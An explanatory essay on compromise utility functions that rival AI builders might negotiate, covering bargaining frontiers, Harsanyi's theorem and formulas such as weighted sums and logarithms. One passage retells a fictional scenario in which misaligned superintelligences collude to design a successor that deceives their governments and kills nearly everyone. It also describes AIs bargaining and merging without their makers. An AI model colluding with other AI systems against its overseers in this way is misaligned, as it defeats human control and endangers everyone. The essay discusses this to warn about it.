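# Compromise utility functions negotiated among rival builders of powerful AI

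## What is a compromise utility function, and who would negotiate one?

A compromise utility function is a single objective for one artificial intelligence that combines the aims of several parties. Suppose two rival companies or states are each trying to build an AI so capable that whoever has it first can determine the long-term future. Each expects the winner's values to shape that future and the loser's to count for little. Under the proposal, they would build one AI together and give it an objective that gives weight to both sets of values, so that neither side's influence depends entirely on finishing first.

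*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017), describes two nations, "allies or adversaries", that must decide whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI together. Their wishes will sometimes conflict, so they need a way to specify how much the system will serve each of them. If they can't agree on one, each can build its own AI instead, which could lead to an arms race that leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. Nobody would then build the joint system, so the question of whose values it should serve would be moot. Critch therefore wants to make the bargain easier to formulate, so that the parties are more likely to reach it.

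### The terms of the bargain

Suppose two projects, A and B, have equal chances of winning a race. A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes, including gambles, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) sets losing the race at 0 and winning it at 100. If A then gives some shared future a utility of 70, A is indifferent between that future and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of winning and a 30 percent chance of losing. The scale applies only to A, so it can't be used to judge whether A's 70 is a greater good than B's 70.

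A *weighted sum* multiplies each party's utility by a number, its *weight*, and adds the results. For two parties the compromise utility function is

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The AI chooses whatever course of action has the highest expected *U*. With equal weights, a shared future worth 70 to each side scores 70, while victory for either side alone scores 50, so the AI brings about the shared future. The economist John Harsanyi gave this formula its best-known justification, though Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that fixed weights are no longer the best the parties can do when they disagree about the facts.

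The *disagreement point* is what each party expects to get if they make no deal. For A and B it is 50 each, since each has an even chance of 100. If the race also carries a 20 percent risk of a disaster that both consider as bad as losing, the disagreement point falls to 40 each.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no party can gain unless another loses. If the parties could have 70 each, a plan that gives them 60 each is not on the frontier, and each would give up 10 by signing it.

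A deal is *individually rational* if it gives every party at least what it expects without one. A plan worth 45 to A and 90 to B might lie on the frontier, but A would refuse it because A expects 50 from the race. In Tomasik's general version of the condition, a faction whose chance of winning is *p* will accept nothing below 100*p* on the scale from 0 to 100. Usually many deals on the frontier meet this condition but differ in who gets more, and the parties haggle over the weights to decide which of these deals to pick.

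### Where the idea came from

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) set out the core of the proposal in *trade or merge?*, a short message posted to the SL4 mailing list that July. Dai began with companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger reduces these problems but introduces agency costs, the losses that arise when people acting on an owner's behalf have interests of their own.

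Dai thought two AIs might be able to merge without the agency costs. They would create a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Because the third AI would pursue exactly the function they agreed on, nobody would have to supervise it afterwards. Each of the original AIs would need to verify this only once, while the new AI was being built. Dai judged this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

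Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily, step by step, into a *singleton*, a single agent with no rivals. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves could all adopt the same utility function instead, perhaps with a trusted third party to enforce the agreement. That process might stop when two groups remain, because they would have no third party left to trust.

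This argument about costs depends almost entirely on the single check made when the AI is built. If that check is unreliable, the agency costs return and are worse than in any company, because the owners cannot dismiss a manager who already holds all the assets.

Six months later the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a related idea on the blog Overcoming Bias, about a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. The post doesn't discuss rival powers or a contest for control, and Bostrom offered the model as a kind of metaphor that was not exactly correct. But it is easy to adapt into a moral parliament for rivals, in which seats are allotted by each party's strength instead of each theory's probability. A party's share of the seats then serves as its weight.

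Tomasik's 2013 essay introduced human rivals, factions with different values that race to control the first artificial general intelligence (an AI with the full range of human abilities). The winner can impose its values on everything within reach. Tomasik asked what bargain would leave every faction better off than the race. Unlike Dai's message, the essay gave each side an explicit fallback and supplied tools from bargaining theory for choosing among acceptable deals. It also assumed, uncomfortably, that each faction's share of the bargain depends on its power, regardless of what anyone considers fair.

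An early use of the phrase "compromise utility function" comes from work on cooperation across a multiverse. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld considered agents in distant parts of the universe, or in other universes, that can never communicate but reason so much alike that one agent's choice is evidence about the others'. He argued that all of them should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions, which Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* calls a "multiverse-wide compromise utility function". A deal between rival projects would also use a weighted sum, but the weights would depend on negotiation and each project's strength.

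The most memorable version is Scott Alexander's, in Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-joking piece of theology for April Fools' Day. Humans have made an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have made one that wants thumbtacks. The two meet. A war could wipe either of them out, and would use up resources that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. Even the winner might come out too weak to face some third party, and the loser might destroy everything in a last act of spite. If both can predict the result, fighting is also redundant. So they perform what Alexander named a *value handshake* ("values handshake" in the original): they merge into one superintelligence that holds both sets of values in proportion to their strength. If the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning, both AIs replace their own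 programming with that of an agreed successor, which makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. (A 60-40 weighting of the two utility functions need not produce a 60-40 mix of products, a flaw that matters a good deal for the choice of formula.)

A more recent essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, argues that the most likely route to a very good future is partial agreement on ethics together with "some kind of trade or compromise". It does not commit to a blended utility function, which is one of several possible kinds of compromise.

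### Other deals that rivals could make

Dai had already compared a blended utility function with trade, in which each side keeps its own AI and exchanges favours. Trade requires no shared objective, and either party can stop if the other cheats, but the two sides must keep bargaining and policing each other indefinitely.

Tomasik suggested that before anyone launches the first self-copying space probes, factions on Earth could either divide the universe into regions or agree on one "compromise payload" to spread everywhere. He noted that the second option prevents factions from cheating by colonising more than their share, since every probe carries the same payload. Alexander gave two more reasons to prefer the merged AI to a treaty giving each side half the universe. Some resources may be better for making paperclips and others for making thumbtacks, and a single owner can put each to its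 best use without trading. A single owner also presents a united front to any newcomer.

A division can look like a blend because it too may involve a jointly built AI. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes three AIs that settle a conflict by splitting space. A Chinese system takes 50 percent, a fugitive American system takes 25 percent, and a third AI manages the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. They then design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the split. The three AIs keep their separate goals and pursue them in their own territory. Under a blend, there would be no separate territories, and one AI would weigh all their goals in every decision.

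Drawing lots for full control is a third possibility. It avoids the losses of a fight but leaves one side with nothing, and in the example of A and B it is worth only 50 to each, against 70 for the shared future. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described a case in which no shared future is worth having. One AI wants paperclips and another staples, and each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and otherwise 0. Splitting the universe in half gives both of them 0. If they merge into an AI that maximises the sum of the two utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is even slightly more likely to succeed, so a party that knows beforehand that its goal is the less likely one will refuse to merge. Both could accept an even draw. The blend is better than drawing lots only when some possible future would satisfy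 both parties fairly well, so it has no advantage when values are all-or-nothing in this way.

Finally, the parties could share command of an AI that simply follows their orders. For example, in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the same forecasting group published in April 2025, the US president merges the trailing AI companies into the leading one, under a structure that balances power between chief executives and government officials. In the group's 2026 scenario, the United States gives its closest allies seats on the committee that oversees its AI. American members alone decide most day-to-day questions, but the allies also vote on specified high-stakes ones, including anything that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

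Under shared command, the members don't have to write down a utility function, and they can change their minds. That flexibility also means the arrangement protects a weaker member only as long as the voting rules hold. A blended utility function gives that member more security because the member's share is part of the AI's own objective, but the parties have to get that objective right the first time.

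All five deals settle who gets what from powerful AI. Governments could instead agree on how fast to build it. An essay that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would keep building, but more slowly. Such an agreement would not settle whose values the eventual systems serve, so it could come before a blend or replace one.

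### Two versions of the proposal

Critch and Tomasik describe a negotiation among people, in which companies, states or factions agree on an objective before the decisive AI exists and then build that AI. Dai and Alexander describe bargaining among finished AIs that each have their own goals, and the humans who made them play no part. Writers move easily between the two versions because both use the same formula.

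The versions are equivalent if each AI faithfully pursues what its makers want. An AI that bargains for them then acts as a very capable ambassador, like the third AI in the 2026 scenario, which reports the whole negotiation to the White House. The versions differ if the AIs are *misaligned*, meaning that their goals are not the ones their makers intended, as in the other ending of *AI 2027*. There, in 2029, the American and Chinese superintelligences propose that both countries replace them with a "consensus" successor, programmed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design the successor together, and both countries install it under international monitoring. The governments believe they have made a deal of the first kind, but the successor pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. The story is fiction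 and gives no evidence of how likely this is, but it shows the danger of leaving AIs to write the compromise, because the result will contain the values of whoever actually writes it.

The case for preferring a sure share to a gamble applies to both versions, as does the mathematics of the weighted sum. Other arguments apply mainly to one. Alexander can set the weights by the odds of victory because the two superintelligences know those odds and agree on them, which human rivals seldom do. An AI might also be able to show another AI what it values. A government has no explicit utility function to show, so its negotiator has to state one and may misstate it. A parliament appeals to human parties partly because they can send delegates without first putting a number on every outcome.

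Dai's single check at construction also assumes that the negotiators can understand the AI they are building. People would need tools to understand it, or would have to rely on their own AIs to check it, which is the mistake the governments make in *AI 2027*. Dai's AIs also hand over everything they own. Companies and states would still exist after signing, with their staff, chips and possibly armies, and could go back on the deal.

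The hope that a compromise utility function would calm a race depends most on the first version. By the time finished AIs are bargaining with each other, their makers have already raced and taken whatever shortcuts they were going to take. The prospect of a later deal could still slow a project down if its leaders expected to keep a fair share of the future even if they finished second. They would have to believe that their AI will bargain faithfully for them, and that the runner-up will still be strong enough for the winner to want a deal.

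## Why might rivals prefer a blend of values to a contest for control?

The main example in Tomasik's essay is a race between two ideologies to build the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of wild animals. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. The two sides have equal resources, so each has a 50 percent chance of total victory. On Tomasik's scale from 0 to 100, the race therefore has an expected value of 50 for each side.

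The ecologists probably don't care about every part of nature equally. They may care more about the diversity of species than the number of animals, and more about big, majestic animals than termites. Some might accept lifelike robots, or simulations of wildlife that leave out the suffering. The welfarists can therefore offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of everything else. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as complete victory. The welfarists would also get about 60 percent of the value of complete victory, so both sides would exchange a gamble with an expected value of 50 percent for a certain 60 percent.

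The guess depends on the ecologists accepting substitutes, and some would not. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to have predators in the local woods and would have been less satisfied with "robot beasties".

### Why the frontier bulges outward

Imagine a graph with the welfarists' utility, *W*, on one axis and the ecologists' utility, *E*, on the other. The race is worth some point on the straight line between the two total victories, and the odds determine which point. At even odds it is 50 each, and if the welfarists have a 20 percent chance it is 20 for them and 80 for the ecologists. A compromise can beat the race for both sides if the Pareto frontier lies outside that line. Tomasik illustrates such a frontier with the formula

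*E* = 100 − *W*²/100

If the ecologists start with total victory, they lose only 1 point when the welfarists gain their first 10, because the welfarists can start with the insects. The ecologists lose 19 when the welfarists gain their last 10, because by then only the animals the ecologists love most remain. A compromise in the middle lets each side have what the other can give up with little loss. On this curve, each side could have about 62 points, close to Tomasik's 60.

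The favourite in a lopsided race has less to gain. At even odds, the ecologists could rise from 50 to 75 without making the welfarists any worse off than in the race. If the ecologists already had a 95 percent chance of winning, they could gain at most 5 points, while the welfarists could go from 5 to about 22. (Where on the frontier the parties settle depends on their weights.)

Overconfidence can also prevent a compromise. If both sides believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 70, and no point on the curve gives both that much. Tomasik lists disagreement about the odds among the possible reasons animals fight instead of splitting the prize.

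### Where the gains come from

Diminishing returns are one reason rivals might prefer a blend. Suppose a party's utility grows with the square root of the resources it controls, and controlling the whole accessible universe is worth 100 to it. Half the universe is then worth about 71, while an even chance of controlling all or none of it is worth only 50. The table compares this case with two others on the same scale.

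| Utility grows with | A certain half | An even chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of resources | 71 | 50 |
| resources themselves | 50 | 50 |
| the square of resources | 25 | 50 |

A party with diminishing returns is *risk-averse* about resources, meaning that it would accept somewhat less on average to avoid a gamble. Tomasik's extreme case is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, perhaps with five or ten backups. A tiny fraction of the universe would satisfy her, and her chance of getting it under a deal is roughly the chance that the deal goes through, which could be vastly higher than her chance of winning the race. A small share would also satisfy people who mainly want humanity to survive. Both sides can benefit even if only one is risk-averse, just as an insurance company that can easily absorb a single claim can profit by insuring people for whom the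 same loss would be serious.

Parties can also gain from compromise because they value different resources. Tomasik imagines that one faction wants paperclips and needs planets with iron and carbon, while another wants to simulate flourishing lives and needs stars for energy. A faction indifferent to risk can treat an even chance of winning everything as if it owned half the planets and half the stars. Both factions then do better if the first trades its stars for the second's planets.

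*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a numerical example of such a swap. Everyday values, such as raising children or having the respect of friends, depend mostly on resources near Earth, while more exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, can be pursued in distant galaxies. Suppose each side values all of its preferred kind of resource at 100 and all of the other kind at 1. An even split of everything is worth 50.5 to each side, but if each takes all of the kind it prefers, both get 100 out of a possible 101. The essay gives a future divided this way about a 5 percent chance, in part because people who now want a good life on Earth might come to want galaxies as well.

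In a Forethought essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider compromise the most likely route to a very good future. They suggest that groups may differ in patience and attitudes to risk, which would give them reasons to trade. A group that wants to benefit people alive today might give up distant galaxies for resources it can use soon. A group more willing to take risks might accept a claim on a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect differences of opinion about the future, a common reason for trade today, to matter less once everyone has superintelligent advice.

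Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides. In one of Tomasik's examples, someone finds a design for staples that has room for paperclips inside. Moorhouse and MacAskill call something that serves two sets of values a *hybrid good*. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Two moral views are *resource-compatible* if some use of the same resources would almost fully satisfy both. This can be true even when the best use according to one view is mostly worthless according to the other.

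A party can also make a concession that is minor to it but matters a lot to someone else. In the future that Tomasik describes, many factions want to run computations that happen to involve suffering. People who care above all about preventing suffering could give those factions stars and planets in return for using suffering-free methods that need slightly more resources. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Toby Ord gave the name "moral trade" to exchanges like this, which leave both parties feeling that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations.

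A blend of values is better than a division of territory at finding hybrid goods, which satisfy both sides at once, and concessions that take little from one side but help the other a lot. A single AI that weighs both sets of values in every decision would look for these everywhere, whereas the owners of separate territories would have to negotiate each one. Diminishing returns don't favor a blend over a division, because a party that is content with half the universe can be given half as its territory.

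Finally, a deal avoids the harm done by conflict. Tomasik asks why two evenly matched bull seals fight over a harem of 100 cows when they could take 50 each and avoid injury. In an AI race, the main harm might be a disaster caused by haste. In the example of projects A and B, a 20 percent risk of disaster lowered the disagreement point from 50 to 40. Any agreement that ended the race would recover those 10 points, even an agreement to draw lots between parties with completely opposed values. Avoiding conflict is therefore a reason to make a deal, but only the other sources of gain favor a blend over other kinds of deal.

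### When a compromise gains nothing

Now suppose one AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Both need the same matter, no object can be both a paperclip and a staple, and each AI values twice as much matter exactly twice as much. Tomasik points out in a footnote that if the paperclip AI has a two-thirds chance of winning a contest that wastes nothing, it is indifferent between the contest and a guaranteed two-thirds of the matter. The staple AI is likewise indifferent between the contest and a guaranteed third. The frontier is then the straight line itself, so no compromise would make both AIs better off than the contest.

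Values of this kind are *linear* in resources, but linearity alone doesn't eliminate the gains. Both sides in the example of near and distant resources had linear values, yet each nearly doubled its utility because they wanted different things. The gains disappear when the values are linear and exclusive and the parties want the same resources.

When agents get increasing returns from resources, a compromise is worse than a gamble. Tomasik imagines an agent who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. All the matter within reach, *M*, would make a brain worth *M*², while half of it would make one worth only *M*²/4. An even chance of getting everything is therefore worth *M*²/2, twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Two such agents should draw lots, as should Dai's AIs, which each need 60 percent of the universe to get any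 utility.

People may also refuse an exchange that seems to benefit them because it involves a *sacred value*, something they will not trade for money. Offering them money can make them even less willing to compromise. According to Tomasik, this happens in disputes over abortion and holy land, and over newer issues such as Iran's nuclear programme. People are more willing to trade one sacred value for another, so a deal may still be possible if each side concedes one. But a weighted sum puts every outcome on a single scale, and some people may object to that whatever the weights are.

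Giving each side more territory won't settle a dispute over one particular place. *Stratified Utopia* concedes that some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, while others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were demolished to make way for it. A commenter raised a harder case, close to Tomasik's own example, in which one person sees the natural world as a pit of suffering and another thinks life in a fully managed environment would be torture. The author replied that people with the first view usually care about scale, so distant galaxies would matter far more to them than Earth. That helps with most animal welfarists, but not with any who cannot accept a single suffering animal on Earth.

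### Which rivals could satisfy each other?

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, another essay on very good futures, calls a moral view *easygoing* if many different futures are close to the best possible one by its standards, and *fussy* if not. An easygoing rival is a good partner for a deal because it is easy to satisfy. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, most people have common-sense values and would be happy with a utopia in the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants as much wellbeing as possible everywhere. If the smaller group takes all the other accessible galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want.

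Two fussy rivals with linear values have much poorer prospects. Each is likely to have a very particular idea of the best use of matter, and a hybrid that satisfies both probably doesn't exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore consider mutual gains especially unlikely between views that are linear in resources and care as much about the far future as about the present. But they mainly ask whether the future will be close to the best possible, which is a much higher standard than rivals need to justify a deal. A deal that raises both sides from 50 to 60 is worth signing even if it falls far short of either side's ideal.

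Similar values can make a deal harder, an effect called the "narcissism of small differences". Suppose Annie and Bob both care most about spiritual worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because worship and forests can coexist, whereas no act of worship can honour both gods. A deal between Annie and Bob is hard because they want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If Bob thought Annie's god almost as good as his own, he would lose little if she won and would have little reason to race her. Two states that each want above all to be the leading power are more like Annie and Bob, since only one of them can come first.

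### How great wealth could change the bargain

The gains from diminishing returns might not last. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that after superintelligence arrives, the people who make the big decisions will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Such people would quickly satisfy their ordinary wants and spend the rest on whatever they never tire of, which might not be anything generous. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough estimate, billionaires today give away only about 6 percent of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

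In February 2026 a follow-up, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, gave an example of how linear wants can come to dominate spending. People in its model have diminishing returns from basic goods and linear returns from simulations of themselves. Someone with $10,000 spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations, and a dictator with $100 trillion still spends only $400 on basics. The paper notes that real people may be different. Today they tend to spend a fairly fixed share of their income on good causes, and rarely increase it much when they learn that a charity is more effective than they thought. Nobody knows whether they would still give that way with such wealth.

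The follow-up also describes a way for people with linear values to gain far more than hybrid goods allow. Two equal parties can at best double what they expect, from 50 to 100. But suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy full of simulations of themselves at 1,000, and any galaxy full of something everyone likes, such as flourishing civilisations, at 1. Each gets 1,000 if they all choose the simulations and a million if they all choose the shared good.

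Everyone would like the others to switch to the shared good while keeping their own galaxy. Forethought suggests taxation as the most reliable solution to this problem. A blended utility function would be another, because nobody would have a private galaxy to hold back. If the function gave a million people equal weight, a galaxy of flourishing civilisations would add a million to the AI's total, and a galaxy of one person's simulations would add only 1,000. If the AI served just the heads of two rival projects, the shared good would add 2 and the simulations would still add 1,000, so the AI would make simulations. The size of the gain can therefore depend on how many people each project actually represents. Even then, patriots might prefer to pool resources with their compatriots for a national cause rather than with the whole world for a universal one.

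MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discussed how the number of people with power matters when answering readers of *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a forum summary of their argument. A reader called OscarD observed that if trade works well, having 10 percent of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1 percent. Giving all power to a few people makes it more likely that good values have either a large share or none, and the chance of a large share doesn't make up for the risk of none. MacAskill agreed that this was the intended argument. Moorhouse suggested that even someone with linear values may gain less when there are few others to trade with, but had not thought the point through.

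Moorhouse and MacAskill add that threats could destroy much of the value of bargaining, and that superintelligence might make contracts unbreakable. They also note that the timing of a bargain can change its result. If people bargained now, many could get most of what they want by securing things they need only in limited amounts. Once they are very rich and have those things, they will care mainly about getting more galaxies, so it will be much harder to satisfy them all. Rivals who expect their wants to change like this have a reason to make a deal before anyone wins the race.

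## Is a weighted sum of values the right formula?

In 1955, Harsanyi proved that a few plausible conditions rule out every way of combining two parties' values except a weighted sum. They rule out, for example, an AI that maximises whichever party's utility is lower, or one that adds a bonus for treating the two equally. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with almost no mathematics. Harsanyi wanted to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, but the proof applies just as well to two rivals who care nothing for each other's wellbeing.

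### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that each party ranks gambles by expected utility, and that whoever decides for the group (here, the AI) does the same. The AI must also obey the *ex-ante Pareto* principle. If every party thinks one gamble is at least as good as another, the AI must too, and if at least one party thinks it is better, the AI must prefer it. "Ex ante" means that the parties judge a gamble before anyone knows how it will turn out. Harsanyi also assumed that the parties and their preferences stay fixed, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

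To see why these assumptions lead to a sum, give A and B each a scale from 0 to 100 and consider two gambles on a fair coin. In the shared-fate gamble, heads gives both parties 100 and tails gives both 0. In the one-winner gamble, heads gives A 100 and B nothing, and tails gives B 100 and A nothing. Each party has an even chance of 100 either way, so neither minds which gamble the AI picks. By the Pareto principle, the AI must be indifferent too. Write *U*(*a*, *b*) for the AI's utility when A gets *a* and B gets *b*, and let *U*(0, 0) be 0. Then

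½*U*(100, 100) = ½*U*(100, 0) + ½*U*(0, 100)

Satisfying both parties is therefore worth exactly as much to the AI as satisfying A alone plus satisfying B alone. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of numbers, so the AI's utility is always the sum of a part that depends on A and a part that depends on B.

Each part must also be proportional to that party's own utility. If B gets 0 whatever happens, only A has a stake, so the AI must rank gambles as A does. A is indifferent between a certain 70 and a 70 percent chance of 100, so *U*(70, 0) is 70 percent of *U*(100, 0). A's part is therefore A's utility times a fixed number, which is A's weight. The same reasoning applies to B's part.

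An AI that gave a bonus for equality would break the Pareto principle. It would prefer the shared-fate gamble, in which the parties always end up equal. If the prize in that gamble were lowered from 100 to 99, both parties would prefer the one-winner gamble, since it gives them an expected 50 instead of 49.5, but an AI with a large enough bonus for equality would still choose the shared-fate one. A LessWrong essay, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, uses this point to argue against writing equality into an AI's goals. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to build an AI around what humanity would want on reflection.) The essay argues that people dislike inequality because they are risk-averse, and that their utility functions already account for this.

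Philosophers and economists still dispute the premises. Some accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes but not for gambles. Others, including the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, reject the independence axiom, one of the four axioms of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when the same chance of a third prospect is mixed into both. Someone who would rather toss a coin for a prize than give it outright to either of two claimants violates the axiom. Another objection, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection", is that numbers derived from gambles may not measure wellbeing.

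Rival builders can ignore Broome's standard objection, because they are bargaining over what they want, whether or not it is good for them. They also have a more practical reason than a moral philosopher to accept the Pareto principle. If the AI's plan violated it, both builders would prefer some other plan and would have no reason to sign the worse one. But rivals may well want a coin toss, and they often disagree about probabilities, and each of these creates a problem for the formula.

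### Every efficient deal has its weights

In principle, a weighted sum excludes no attractive deals if the frontier is *convex*, meaning that it has no dents, because every point on it then maximises the sum for some choice of weights.

If you lay a ruler against the outside of a bulging frontier so that it touches at the chosen point, all points along the ruler have the same weighted sum, for weights that depend on the ruler's slope. Everything the parties could achieve lies on the ruler or below it, so the chosen point has the highest sum available. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, stresses that anyone who knows which outcome the parties chose can also work backwards to find each party's weight.

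Lotteries guarantee that the frontier has no dents. If the parties can draw lots between two plans, they can reach every point on the straight line between them, so the frontier never dips below that line. In Critch's model, the jointly owned machine can generate a random number at the start, use it to choose between plans, and then follow the chosen plan for good.

In Tomasik's example of the ecologists and the animal welfarists, the frontier is *E* = 100 − *W*²/100. Equal weights select the point where the welfarists get 50 and the ecologists get 75. The welfarists would also get 50 from an evenly matched race, so they would gain nothing from the compromise. Giving both sides about 62 requires weights of roughly 0.55 for the welfarists and 0.45 for the ecologists. Equal weights can therefore produce very unequal gains, and the parties may do better to agree on an outcome first and then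 work out the weights.

### When the sum goes to extremes

Alexander's two AIs agreed on a universe with paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Suppose that a unit of matter makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and that each AI's utility is simply the number of its favourite item. If there are *p* paperclips and *t* thumbtacks, the obvious compromise utility function is

0.6*p* + 0.4*t*

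The merged AI gets 0.6 utility from a unit of matter if it makes a paperclip and 0.4 if it makes a thumbtack. This is true of every unit, so it makes only paperclips. If someone invents a thinner thumbtack, so that a unit of matter makes 1.6 of them, each unit yields 0.64 as thumbtacks and the AI makes only thumbtacks. At exactly 1.5 thumbtacks per unit, it would be indifferent between all possible mixes, and the slightest extra consideration could decide how it uses all the matter.

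The frontier here is a straight line, so a weighted sum is maximised either at one end or at every point along it, and no choice of weights singles out a point in the middle. The 60-40 mix does maximise a weighted sum (with equal weights, when the two items cost the same), but every other mix maximises the same sum. The paper *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* avoids this by considering only strictly convex sets of options, whose frontiers have no straight stretches, so that a sum of utilities has exactly one maximum.

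Parties with linear values may not object to an extreme outcome if they don't know in advance which extreme it will be. Suppose there is an even chance that each unit of matter can make two paperclips or one thumbtack, and an even chance that each can make one paperclip or two thumbtacks. With 100 units of matter and equal weights, the AI makes 200 of whichever item takes less matter, so each side expects 100 of its own item. If the AI always used half the matter for each item, each side would expect only 75. Both should therefore prefer the AI that makes only one item. They will disagree only if one side can already tell that it is likely to lose, and that side will then refuse to sign the agreement.

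Values with diminishing returns avoid the problem. If each side's utility is the square root of the number of items it gets, an AI with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 makes about 69 percent paperclips and 31 percent thumbtacks. For a 60-40 mix, the weights would have to be about 0.55 and 0.45. A plain weighted sum thus works tolerably well for risk-averse parties, who also gain the most from sharing. It does badly when parties have linear values and want to use the same matter, but such parties' only reason to make a deal is to avoid the harm of a race or a war.

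### Three repairs

Parties who want to avoid that harm still need a formula that won't leave one of them with nothing by design. They could hold a lottery, divide the matter by a fixed rule, or maximise a sum of logarithms:

0.6 ln *p* + 0.4 ln *t*

The logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as its input grows and falls without limit as the input approaches zero, so the AI gains a lot from the first few thumbtacks and very little from the last few paperclips. It stops shifting matter between the two when 0.6/*p* equals 0.4/*t*, which happens at the 60-40 mix. Making each thumbtack from less matter doesn't change how the AI divides the matter, because it adds the same constant to the total whatever the AI does. The table shows what each rule does with 100 units of matter.

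| Rule | One thumbtack per unit | 1.6 thumbtacks per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 100 paperclips | 160 thumbtacks |
| 60-40 lottery | 60% chance of 100 paperclips, otherwise 100 thumbtacks | 60% chance of 100 paperclips, otherwise 160 thumbtacks |
| Fixed 60-40 split of matter | 60 paperclips, 40 thumbtacks | 60 paperclips, 64 thumbtacks |
| Sum of logarithms | 60 paperclips, 40 thumbtacks | 60 paperclips, 64 thumbtacks |

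The lottery is the only repair that works for all-or-nothing values like those of Dai's paperclip and staple AIs. But no expected-utility maximiser can prefer a lottery to each of its possible results, because a gamble's expected utility is never higher than that of its best result. The parties can avoid this problem by tossing a coin first and then building an AI that serves only the winner. One commenter on the *CEV* essay found this unsatisfying, because the coin decides the outcome and the resulting AI doesn't embody what the two parties jointly wanted, though that may not bother parties who only want a fair chance.

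A fixed split guarantees each side something, but it can waste resources. Suppose that half of the 100 units are iron, which makes two paperclips or one thumbtack per unit, and the other half are brass, which makes one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If the AI gives 60 percent of each metal to paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks. If it instead uses all the iron for paperclips and all the brass for thumbtacks, it makes 100 of each, which is better for both sides. The sum of logarithms finds this arrangement without any special instructions. The plain weighted sum does too, because the frontier now has a corner at this arrangement, and the sum is highest there.

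Logarithms also have a drawback, since they make the AI more cautious than its owners. Suppose the AI must choose between 40 items for each side and an even chance of either 10 or 100 for each side. Owners with linear values prefer the gamble, which gives them 55 on average. The AI refuses it, because the average of ln 10 and ln 100 is about ln 32, which is less than ln 40. Since both sides prefer the gamble, the AI's choice violates the Pareto principle, which Harsanyi's theorem implies must sometimes happen.

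The parties can avoid this by applying the logarithms to the numbers each side *expects* at the outset and having the AI choose a complete plan on that basis. The plan with the gamble then scores ln 55, which beats ln 40. But the AI has to stick to the plan afterwards. If it recalculated once it knew which item needed less matter, it would start dividing matter between the two sides again, and they would lose the benefit of the gamble.

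Critch suggests addressing the same difficulty with a smaller change, by altering the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves. The parties could then aim for a particular point and give up almost nothing. Critch left the exact form of the adjustment for later work.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's framework also requires the parties to agree on probabilities. In a 2004 paper on the theorem, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler call this requirement rather restrictive, because much disagreement comes from different beliefs, not different values. It is certainly restrictive for AI developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked at the time, observed that developers hold a wide range of views on how hard it is to make an AI do what its makers intend.

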